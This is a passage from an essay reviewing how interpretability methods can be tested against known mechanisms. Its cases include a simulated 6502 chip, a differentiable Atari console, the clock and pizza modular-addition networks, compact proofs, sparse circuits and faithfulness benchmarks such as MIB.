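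In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), other researchers used the same simulator and games and treated the effects of single lesions as the ground truth. They disturbed one transistor at a time and recorded which others changed. They then trained an algorithm to infer these effects from activity in one part of the chip and tested it on another part. They preferred the lesion effects to the wiring diagram because the diagram does not distinguish cause from effect.

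Such an answer key works for the narrow question of which transistors affect which others when disturbed one at a time. But it misses whatever single lesions miss, and a method could get a perfect score on it without anyone learning that the chip contains an adder.

### Making a console differentiable

Many methods for explaining neural networks, including edge attribution patching, need gradients. An ordinary processor has no useful gradients because its values jump from one whole number to another. In 2026, another group rebuilt the entire Atari console in software to make it possible to calculate gradients through it. They wrote one version in the programming language Julia and another in Python with the JAX library, and coding agents did much of the work. Unlike the simulator Jonas and Kording used, both versions reproduce the effects of each machine instruction without simulating individual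 transistors.

One change concerns reading from memory. Suppose that four memory cells contain 12, 40, 7 and 99, and the program reads the third. The console multiplies each cell by 0 or 1 and adds the results:

0 × 12 + 0 × 40 + 1 × 7 + 0 × 99 = 7

This dot product gives the same answer as an ordinary read but also has a gradient. A small increase in the third cell increases the result by the same amount, and changes in the other cells have no effect. The cartridge, which holds the game's program, can be treated the same way, rather like the weights of a neural network.

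Branches are harder. A *branch* is an instruction that makes the program jump to another address if some condition holds and otherwise continue to the next instruction. To give it a gradient, the developers blend the two addresses:

soft address = (1 − g) × (next address) + g × (jump address), where g = 1/(1 + e^(−αz))

Here z is 1 if the condition holds and −1 if it does not, and α controls how sharply g switches between 0 and 1. If the next address is 100, the jump address is 120, the condition holds and α is 2, then g is 0.88 and the soft address is 117.6. The program has no instruction at 117.6, and rounding to 118 would still send the program to the wrong address.

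The developers solve this with a *straight-through estimator*. The machine uses

soft address + stop(hard address − soft address)

where the hard address is the correct one, 120, and "stop" means that the gradient calculation treats the expression in brackets as a constant. In the forward run, the sum is 117.6 + 2.4 = 120, so the program jumps correctly. In the gradient calculation, the second term disappears and the smooth slope of the soft address remains. The developers prove that this version always behaves exactly like the ordinary one, whatever the value of α.

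Without the estimator, the blended values would have to be close enough to round correctly every time. The developers tested this on Space Invaders, with memory reads slightly blurred too. The program first went wrong at instruction 1,216 with α at 5, but made no mistakes in 3,000 instructions with α at 6. At α = 6, the blended address for the longest possible jump, 127 bytes, is off by only about 0.3, so it still rounds correctly.

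They also compared both versions with xitari, an emulator (a program that imitates the console) that DeepMind had released with its early game-playing AI. All 64 games matched in every byte of the console's working memory and every pixel of the screen. One game used uninitialised memory as a source of random numbers, and xitari filled that memory according to the computer's clock, so the game ran differently every time until the developers gave that memory fixed starting values.

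This is strong evidence that the reconstruction is accurate, though the test was short. It covered memory for 30 frames after start-up, about half a second of play, and the picture for 60 frames, about one second. For Space Invaders, the developers also report an exact match in a scene 35 seconds after the start. The comparison was with another emulator, xitari, so the reconstruction could share any mistakes xitari makes about the original hardware.

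### Moving the cannon

The developers demonstrate the gradients by asking which parts of the Space Invaders screen the joystick affects. Pushing the joystick to the right moves the player's cannon to the right. Yet the gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, so someone who took it as a measure of influence would wrongly conclude that the joystick does nothing.

This happens because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number. A tiny push on a simulated joystick does not change that number, so no pixel changes. The gradient is correct for the tiny push but gives no information about a real one, which moves the cannon at least one column. Nearly flat slopes may have hurt plain edge attribution patching on InterpBench in a similar way.

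To restore the gradient, the developers added a *differentiable sampler*, which lets the cannon sit between two columns and splits its brightness between them. Suppose the cannon fills columns 10, 11 and 12 with brightness 1 on a black screen, and we move it right by a small distance ε.

| Column | Brightness before | Brightness after | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 − ε | −1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
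| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | ε | +1 |

Each of the two inner columns loses as much brightness on one side as it gains on the other, so only the edges of the cannon have a gradient. The developers found this pattern in the real game, where all of the gradient for a push to the right fell on the cannon. They also asked which joystick direction would move the cannon right. The gradient was +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

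### How much the joystick example shows

The example clearly shows that a gradient can mislead, and the console makes the mistake easy to verify. It is weaker evidence that the repaired gradient can be used to discover how a game works, because the developers already knew that the cannon's position was the missing link and put the sampler there. The sampler smooths only that position, so a gradient that passes through it can hardly reach any other part of the picture. The perfect score on the cannon therefore shows little more than that the code works. A harder test would smooth the positions of all the moving objects in the same way and check whether the joystick's gradient still singled out the cannon.

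A push to the right moves the cannon, but it also changes where the next shot goes, which may affect the score and which invader disappears. An answer key would have to specify how many frames after the push it covers.

The size of the gradients also depends on choices that have no effect on the game. For the jump from address 100 to 120, the straight-through estimator gives these values:

| Sharpness α | Soft address | Address the program uses | Gradient with respect to z |
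|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 117.6 | 120 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 119.95 | 120 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 120.00 | 120 | 0.0000008 |

The machine behaves identically in all three cases, but the gradient differs by a factor of several million. In a published demonstration with a moving invader, the gradient peaked near α = 6 and fell to about half its peak at α = 2 and 15 per cent at α = 20. The developers therefore call these *surrogate* gradients, meaning derivatives of a smooth substitute. Nobody can say that any one value of α gives the true influence of a branch.

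The developers say that they have built a foundation but not yet a benchmark, that they have not ranked any explanation methods, and that their gradients explain the console rather than a trained player. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of explanation methods on their system. *JAXtari* (2026) describes a separate project that rewrites the logic of Atari games in JAX. Researchers can use it to change a game's rules or appearance and see whether a trained player still succeeds, which tests what the player relies on.

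Turning the console into a benchmark would require an answer key that did not come from the surrogate gradients. A key made from those gradients would unfairly favor methods that use the same smoothing, much as scoring explanations by deleting words favors occlusion. Researchers could instead build the key from interventions. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, so they could change each byte in turn, record which pixels differ a fixed number of frames later, and check whether a method ranks the influential bytes first. This would take little compute, because the JAX version can run thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics card, at about three million instructions a second in total. Like the transistor lesions, however, the test would measure only influence.

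### Which description counts as the truth

A processor can be described correctly in more than one way. Suppose a game moves the cannon by adding 1 to a stored position. All of the following descriptions of that event would be true.

| Level | Account of the same event |
|---|---|
| Task | The player steers the cannon to the right |
| Algorithm | If the joystick points right, the position increases by 1 |
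| Instructions | The program loads a byte, adds 1 and writes it back |
| Parts of the chip | The decoder switches on the adder, and a register receives the sum |
| Transistors | Certain switches open and others close |

An explanation that is correct at one level may be marked wrong if the answer key describes another. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels that cover most of this list: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. Jonas and Kording accept that we want to understand a brain at all three. But when they judged the analyses of the 6502, they mostly asked whether a method led towards the chip's parts, such as registers and adders.

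In *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, Krauss and Schilling (2020) consider the algorithm the most important level, at least for their subject, tinnitus. They argue that only someone who knows the algorithms of normal hearing can work out in detail what goes wrong after hearing loss. They also think the analyses of the chip failed partly because nobody started with a hypothesis. If the researchers had suspected that the chip does arithmetic, they could have looked for adders. Jonas and Kording make the same point.

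The choice of level matters when we apply the result to neural networks. A console's hardware is the same for every game, and the cartridge supplies the program. In a language model, the counterpart of the hardware is the architecture, the fixed arrangement of attention heads and MLP layers, which researchers already understand because they designed it. They want to explain what training has put into the weights, which is closer to working out a game's program than to discovering that a processor has an adder. By this analogy, Jonas and Kording tested the methods on the hardware, which corresponds to the part of a neural network that researchers already understand.

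The analogy is imperfect, because a trained network has no separate list of instructions. But it suggests that the differentiable console, which treats the cartridge like a set of weights, is a more relevant target than the transistors. The drawback is that the answer at that level isn't known in advance. We know every byte on a cartridge, just as we know every weight in a network, but somebody still has to work out which byte holds the cannon's position and why the program changes it. The console's makers can call it fully specified without having explained any particular game. The answer for a program would have to be a recovered mechanism, as it is for a network decoded after training.

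When a system can be explained correctly at several levels, a benchmark can state in advance which level it tests and judge explanations by their predictions instead of their wording. Jonas and Kording mention a useful criterion from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, that we understand a part if we can describe its inputs, outputs and transformation so accurately that a synthetic part could replace it. One could replace the adder with a few lines of code that add two bytes, and check whether every game still runs. We could not write that code from an account of the adder as "the Donkey Kong region". An account in terms of gates and one in terms of arithmetic are both correct, and both would pass.

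### Does failure on a processor predict failure on a network?

Jonas and Kording argue that if a method fails on a simple processor, we have little reason to trust it on a brain. The chip should be the easier case because it is deterministic, it has only one type of transistor, and researchers can record or change anything in the simulation. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising from processors to brains, because the two differ in design, speed and the number of connections per element.

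Lesion studies of the processor are hard to compare with those of a language model, because many lesions in the chip destroy everything, while most in the language model change too little. The processor uses the same adder for every addition in every program, so damage to it spreads to almost everything. Forcing on a single transistor stopped all three games in 44 per cent of cases, and a lesion that stops every game reveals little about what the part does. In a language model, an attention head acts at only one point in the sequence of layers, and other heads may compensate for its loss. Gupta and colleagues found that swapping a single component of the proposed indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small rarely changed the answer.

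The methods differ as well. Jonas and Kording tested techniques from neuroscience that mostly describe activity, and their lesions only forced transistors on. They did not run interchange interventions, which can show what information a value carries, or score the methods. Their conclusion that the results fall short of a satisfying understanding is a judgement, though a well-supported one, and a less demanding reader might give the factorization some credit for finding the clock. We therefore cannot use the study to estimate how well ACDC or a sparse autoencoder would do on the chip, let alone on a language model.

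Trained networks may also lack the kind of explanation that a processor has. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) ask how far one can compress a description of a system that works well. Three rules are enough to make a tic-tac-toe player unbeatable, but nobody has found a short set of rules that does the same for Go, and however many rules one writes down, the ones left out still matter. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks that recognise everyday images below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the compressed versions.

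Lillicrap and Kording think this is because most of the information in such a network comes from the world, which is full of details that follow from no general rule. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them. They conclude that we may do better to understand how a network learns, since people can write the learning procedure in a few pages of code. Unlike such a network, the 6502 has a compact description, because the small team of engineers who made it worked from one and needed to understand their own design.

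If Lillicrap and Kording are right, a method that succeeds on the processor by looking for a tidy hierarchy of parts could find nothing in a large network or, worse, report a hierarchy that isn't there. A method that fails on the processor could still be useful for the less tidy structure of a network. But they do not claim to have proved that trained networks resist compact description, and they allow that people may one day find such a description. Their argument also does not apply equally to every network. Small networks trained on arithmetic can have short descriptions, and a large network that needs millions of facts might still use a simple procedure to look them up.

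The processor is most useful as a counterexample. Its tuned transistors show that a component's activity can follow brightness without the component representing brightness. The processor also shows that a component's function can't be reliably inferred from the one task that fails without it. A single exception refutes a general rule, so these conclusions hold even if the processor doesn't resemble a network. A researcher who finds such a component in a language model therefore needs further evidence about what it does. To find out how often these inferences go wrong in trained networks, researchers have to test them on trained networks whose mechanisms they know.

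## Ordinarily trained networks decoded afterwards

The best-known trained network with a recovered mechanism is a small transformer that does modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Training penalised only wrong answers and, through the common technique of weight decay, large weights.

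The network quickly memorised the training pairs but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. By then the network must have learned something more general than a table of answers, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to identify it.

### Addition by rotation

The numbers from 0 to P − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle. Adding b then means moving b steps round the circle, and one step past P − 1 returns to 0, so wrapping around needs no separate operation. A network can store a point on the circle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. Let w = 2πk/P, where the whole number k is the *frequency*, the number of times the sequence from 0 to P − 1 winds round the circle.

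The network first converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the MLP layer then combine these by the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

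A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the c that equals a + b modulo P gets the highest score.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, the coordinates of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97) and those of 4 are (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas combine them into (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 2, the correct answer. The table shows the scores for every candidate and the effect of adding a second frequency.

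| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two, because the two waves are both high only at the right answer. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of 0.0015, which explains why the network uses several.

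### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm against the network's weights. They took a Fourier transform of the vectors that the network assigns to the 113 numbers and found only six of the 56 possible frequencies present to any notable degree. The later parts of the network mainly used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the network uses this algorithm, the weights that lead from the neurons to the output scores should consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. These ten patterns reproduce the weights with an error of less than 0.55 per cent.

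The activations fit too. Along each of the ten matching directions, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in all 1.4 million output scores. A simple formula in a single frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss on the task. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

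| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Formulas replace the 433 neurons | 0.00000025 |
| Five cosines replace the output scores | 0.00000005 |
| The MLP's output keeps only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| The MLP's output loses the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

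Some of these simplifications improved the network. This supports the claim that the algorithm accounts for the network's correct answers, but it also means the algorithm is not a complete description. The trained network also does something that makes its answers slightly worse, and 79 neurons do not fit the single-frequency formula well. Scoring an interpretability method against the algorithm alone would wrongly penalize it for reporting this extra activity.

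The account also explained why accuracy on new pairs jumped late in training, although the jump had not been used to find the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network at earlier stages of training and tested it on its training pairs. Performance without them kept worsening from about the 1,400th pass through the data, so the network was already coming to depend on the rotation algorithm. The jump came only around the 9,400th pass, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. This kind of support is hard to get from faithfulness scores alone, and it makes the account one of the better candidates for a recovered mechanism.

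### The clock and the pizza

A slightly different network can do the same task in another way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the rotation algorithm the *clock* and trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it gave both numbers equal weight. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, and ordinary attention can help with the multiplication. Fixed attention can only add the coordinates, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle:

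½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and the direction of that line depends only on a + b. The network therefore has to work out which line, or which thin slice around it, contains the midpoint. This is the *pizza* algorithm. Its MLP layer doubles the angle and removes the sign, so the score for candidate c is

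|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. It shrinks towards zero when they are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The next table gives the correct answer's score for four sums that equal 2 modulo 7.

| Sum | Clock, either frequency | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 2 |
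|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 6 + 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The pizza algorithm is weak on 6 + 3 at one frequency but strong at the other, so a network can compensate for the weak cases by running several copies at different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

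The score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the fixed-attention network, as the pizza formula predicts, but not in the ordinary one. The researchers also isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network and compared its output scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Someone who knew only the clock formula might have taken 75 per cent as fairly good support for it and been wrong about the mechanism.

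Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and ordinary. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, while those with less tended to learn the pizza, though wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched to the clock. Some networks may run the clock on one circle and the pizza on another, and many seem to run neither. Among networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some placed the numbers along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions. The threshold for a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have arranged the numbers in imperfect circles, but the researchers left the non-circular networks for later work.

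A benchmark therefore has to establish the mechanism separately for each trained network it includes, because a network can do modular addition without using the clock algorithm.

### Disagreement over permutations

Researchers have also disagreed about networks trained on other mathematical groups. A *group* is a set with an operation that obeys certain rules. One example is the numbers from 0 to P − 1 with modular addition. Another is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the operation is doing one rearrangement after another.

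In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks use the same method for all groups. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. To combine a and b, the network would multiply their matrices, then score each possible answer c by how close its matrix is to the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method is the clock algorithm.

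In 2024, Stander and colleagues decoded networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and reached a different conclusion. They found circuits based on *cosets*, equal-sized blocks into which a group divides, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). For example, all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place form one block. If one rearrangement moves the first object to fourth place, and the next moves whatever is in fourth place to third, the combined rearrangement must belong to that block. This narrows 120 possible answers to 24, and a few more tests of this kind leave only one.

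Both teams can measure the weights correctly and still disagree in this way. Any pattern over a group, including one that marks a coset, is a combination of entries from the group's matrices. Finding those entries in the weights therefore does not show that the network multiplies matrices.

Later in 2024, Wu and colleagues gave a fuller description of these networks that combines parts of both accounts. They tested it in an unusual way, by using it to prove how accurate the networks are.

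### One template for several circuits

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are all versions of one strategy, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem concerns numbers such as 15 that are products of factors with no common divisor greater than 1. To add 11 and 9 modulo 15, one can first work out that the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 5. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, those that meet the first condition are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and those that meet the second are 0, 5 and 10. The answer is 5, the only number in both lists.

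A prime modulus such as 7 has no factors to use, but the earlier table of scores for 5 + 4 shows something similar. The scores are positive for 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1, and for 2, 5 and 6 at frequency 2. Only the right answer, 2, is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets *approximate cosets*. The numbers 5, 2 and 6 are neighbours on a path round the circle in steps of 4, and the neuron's activity fades gradually with distance along that path.

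They trained transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers and found that waves of this kind described first-layer neurons very well. In most settings, they could replace those neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. Deeper transformer layers needed additional terms. For addition modulo 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, then m of them are enough, with probability at least ρ, for the right answer to beat all others by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that

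m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a probability of 0.9 and a lead of one tenth, the formula gives m > 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. The network that Nanda and colleagues decoded uses five. McCracken and colleagues also found that the number of learned frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as they had predicted.

This is good evidence for a shared pattern, but it does not make the clock and the pizza the same mechanism, because they compute their waves differently and give different scores to 6 + 3. McCracken and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare their algorithm to a general search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. Their definition of an approximate coset is also broad enough that any neuron that follows a simple wave is active on one, so the experiments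 mainly test whether the neurons follow simple waves. The extension to all groups remains a conjecture, since McCracken and colleagues did not examine the groups between the simplest case and permutations.

As with the processor, what counts as correct depends on the level of description. If a method returns "rotation" for a pizza network, that answer is right about the general template but wrong about how the network combines a and b.

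### Explanations that prove something

Variance explained and ablation results leave room for judgement about how good an explanation is. In 2024, Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test called a *compact proof*. The explanation must yield a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. Researchers then judge the explanation by how high that guaranteed accuracy is and how much computation it takes to check the proof.

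Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but this takes a lot of compute. If each input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are already 16.8 million inputs. An explanation of the network can reduce the compute needed for the proof by showing that the network must be right on many inputs for the same reason.

In the small example of addition modulo 7, the ideal clock with two frequencies gives the right answer a score of 2 and the runner-up 0.40, a lead of 1.60, on every input. If we can show from the weights that none of the network's actual scores differs from the ideal by more than 0.5, then the right answer scores at least 1.5 and the others at most 0.9. This proves that the network is always correct without running it on any input. If we can only show that the error is at most 0.9, the right answer might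 score 1.1 and a wrong one 1.3, so we can't prove the network correct this way even if it never makes a mistake.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts gave better guarantees. The main difficulty was that small unexplained errors add up, because a proof has to allow for the worst case at every step, although those worst cases may never occur together.

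Proofs also expose steps that an explanation has skipped. Zhong and colleagues ran the pizza network's MLP layer on all possible inputs and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but they did not fully explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the layer as performing a form of numerical integration, in which each neuron contributes roughly one thin rectangle to the area under a curve.

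For the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues turned their description into a proof that took about a third of the time needed to run every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for a little under half of the networks they trained. They could not get useful guarantees from the earlier accounts. This suggests those accounts were missing something, though it does not show they were false, because a correct but vague description may be impossible to turn into a proof.

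A compact proof certifies only that a network is accurate on a stated set of inputs, not that it normally works the way the proof suggests. In the three-component network described earlier, A copies the input x, B subtracts A's output from x, and C adds their outputs. A one-line proof shows that this network is always correct, because C outputs A + (x − A) = x whatever A writes. The proof is valid and about as short as possible, but it relies on B, which writes 0 in every ordinary run, and omits the fact that A copies the input. Another proof could start from what A does and reach the same guarantee, so two different explanations can both get full marks.

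### Training for simple circuits

Training can also make a network easier to decode by encouraging simplicity without choosing a circuit. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 with *weight-sparse* transformers, in which training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers trained the models on computer code and then removed everything that a particular task did not need. One of the remaining circuits closes quoted text with a matching quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another records whether the mark was single or double, and an attention head later copies that information to the place where the text ends.

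A researcher who worked on the project writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that such circuits often need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (the individual numbers that a head passes on). The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, which performs a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, has 26 heads with 64 channels each. The sparse circuits also passed a slightly harder ablation test, which replaced everything else in the model with averages over all the training text. This removes more information than using averages over examples of a single task.

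These models fall between planted circuits and naturally trained models. Nobody designed the circuit they use to close a quotation, so it can surprise the people who trained them. But their training strongly favoured circuits that are easy to read, so a method that works on them may fail on ordinary models with dense connections. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that neurons picked at random from the model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team isolated. It also says that averaging is a weaker test than the strictest available, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures researchers have devised.

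A sparse circuit is better ground truth than most circuits proposed for language models because a person can follow every connection in it within about a day. It is still uncertain whether the removed parts also contribute when the model runs normally, and the main evidence is again ablation.

### When only the task is known

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied models whose task is fully known but whose mechanism is not. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For instance, a model given proofs of p and q and asked to prove "(p and q) or r" should choose the left side of the "or" and then prove "p and q". Sheng and Fu wrote the rules that generate these problems, so they know exactly how each complex problem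 is built from simple ones.

They extracted circuits from an ordinary model and from one with 75 per cent of its weights set to zero, then tested whether the two models share a circuit. They listed the ten highest-ranked parts in each circuit and divided the number of parts on both lists by the number on at least one. A result of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they have no parts in common.

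| What the lists contain | Overlap | Overlap of random lists |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, ties broken by the heads' numbering | 0.666 | 0.199 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | not given |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.155 |

The first two rows use the same circuits and scores. Many heads had equal scores, and the usual procedure filled the remaining places in numerical order, which put the same heads on both lists. Suppose three heads stand out in each model, with none in common, and hundreds of others tie for fourth place. If the same seven tied heads fill the remaining places on both lists, the overlap is 7 out of 13, or 0.54, although the models share no important heads.

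The result for connections also depends on how the random lists are drawn. The lists in the table favour connections with high scores, and an overlap of 0.163 is unremarkable compared with theirs. If every connection is equally likely to be drawn, the average overlap is 0.126, and 0.163 would be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Sheng and Fu also ranked the heads of another pair of models, using a different method that produced no ties. The average overlap was 0.00585, about what chance would give. The two models would have this average if they shared a single head on just one of the nine tasks.

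Low overlap does not show that the models use different mechanisms, however, because reordering the heads within a layer does not change what the model computes. In an example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, both models followed the same broad route from reading the problem to writing the answer but used different components along the way. Comparing components can show whether two models run the same algorithm only if we know which components correspond.

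The circuits are also far from explanations. In one set of experiments, the most compact type of circuit kept between 51 and 78 per cent of the available components on average. More encouragingly, Sheng and Fu took a sparse model and ablated the components that belonged to the circuit for a complex problem but not to the circuits for its simpler parts. Accuracy fell on all five complex tasks, in one case from 97.5 to 29.5 per cent, and stayed above 99 per cent on the simple ones. But the ablated sets contained between about 3,000 and 20,500 components, and nobody has said what each one does.

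The models' mistakes give another reason not to use the proof rules as an answer key. The best models solved 95.8 per cent of problems that resembled those in training. When the researchers changed the distractors, relabelled the problem, stated the goal first or required deeper proofs, average accuracy never exceeded 2.9 per cent. A system that applied the rules in general form, and could read the new formats, would not fail like this. We cannot tell from the rules whether the models apply them only after recognising a familiar layout or rely on patterns that happen to agree with them on familiar problems.

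The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition give the same answer to every sum. Even when a network makes no mistakes, the definition of addition is therefore not enough to determine which of the two it uses.

### Decoded networks as test cases

The modular-addition networks are useful because ordinary training produced their mechanisms and the evidence for those mechanisms does not rest on ablation alone. Researchers can also read the weights, derive what they should do and check every possible input. A good way to use these networks would be to train a mixture of clock and pizza networks, label each one with the tests that Zhong and colleagues developed, and ask a method to tell them apart. The method should also identify the frequencies each network uses. These vary between networks, so a description of the clock copied from the literature would not be enough. This matters for methods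 that rely on language models, which may have been trained on text about modular addition.

These networks are less suitable for testing ACDC-style circuit discovery. A network with four heads and one MLP layer has few edges, and most of them matter. The interesting structure is a set of directions and frequencies inside the components, which can't be described by a list of edges. To test a sparse autoencoder, the benchmark's makers would first have to decide what it should find. Each number on a circle is a mixture of two coordinates, and it is not obvious whether the autoencoder should find the coordinates, the circle or the individual numbers.

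The networks are also very small. The one that Nanda and colleagues decoded has about 227,000 parameters, roughly one five-hundredth as many as GPT-2 Small. It performs one task with one algorithm, so it cannot be used to test whether a method works on many tasks that share components. Nanda and colleagues say that decoding it took a great deal of manual work. Small size does not guarantee success either. *AlgZoo*, a collection that appeared in January 2026, consists of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted.

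## Language models with circuits proposed by researchers

The networks that researchers have fully decoded are tiny, so a method that works on them may still fail on a language model. Testing the method on a language model requires a substitute for the correct answer, which isn't known. As substitutes, researchers use circuits that others have proposed for particular behaviours and faithfulness scores, which need no proposed circuit. Two recent projects also tried planted circuits, which gives some idea of how good these substitutes are.

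### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied proposal is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023. In the earlier example, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should name Mary. Wang and colleagues ablated or swapped individual components and traced the effects back from the output. In their account, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and heads called *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes heads that lower the score of the correct name, and backup heads that take over when the name movers are ablated.

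The account seems broadly right. Geng and colleagues represented the circuit as 963 edges, about 3 per cent of the model's graph, and replaced the values on the other connections with resampled ones. The circuit still gave the same answer as the full model 99 per cent of the time. When they replaced a fifth of the circuit's edges with random ones, agreement fell to 66 per cent on average.

But all their prompts put the names in the same order, so the circuit may differ on other prompts. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, other researchers have found ordinary inputs on which the circuit fails systematically. A separate study traced one circuit per prompt and found that the circuits fell into families. The same name mover could carry different signals depending on the prompt's template.

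Other proposed circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour less well. One, which completes Python documentation in a four-layer transformer, gave the full model's answer only 34 per cent of the time in the same test. Subnetwork probing on edges found circuits of the same size that averaged 37 per cent. Anyone who used the proposed circuit as ground truth would score those circuits lower for differing from it.

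### Scoring methods by faithfulness

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and does not rely on proposed circuits. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing two-digit arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the prompt, and answering school science questions.

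Each discovery method ranks the model's edges. Mueller and colleagues then build circuits of increasing size from the ranking, starting with 0.1 per cent of the edges. Everything outside a circuit takes its values from a *counterfactual* input. In the sentence about Mary and John, the counterfactual would replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Bob", so that no name repeats. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

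f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the gap between the raw scores of a right and a wrong answer, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same gap as the full model. The value can exceed 1, for instance if the circuit omits heads that work against the right answer.

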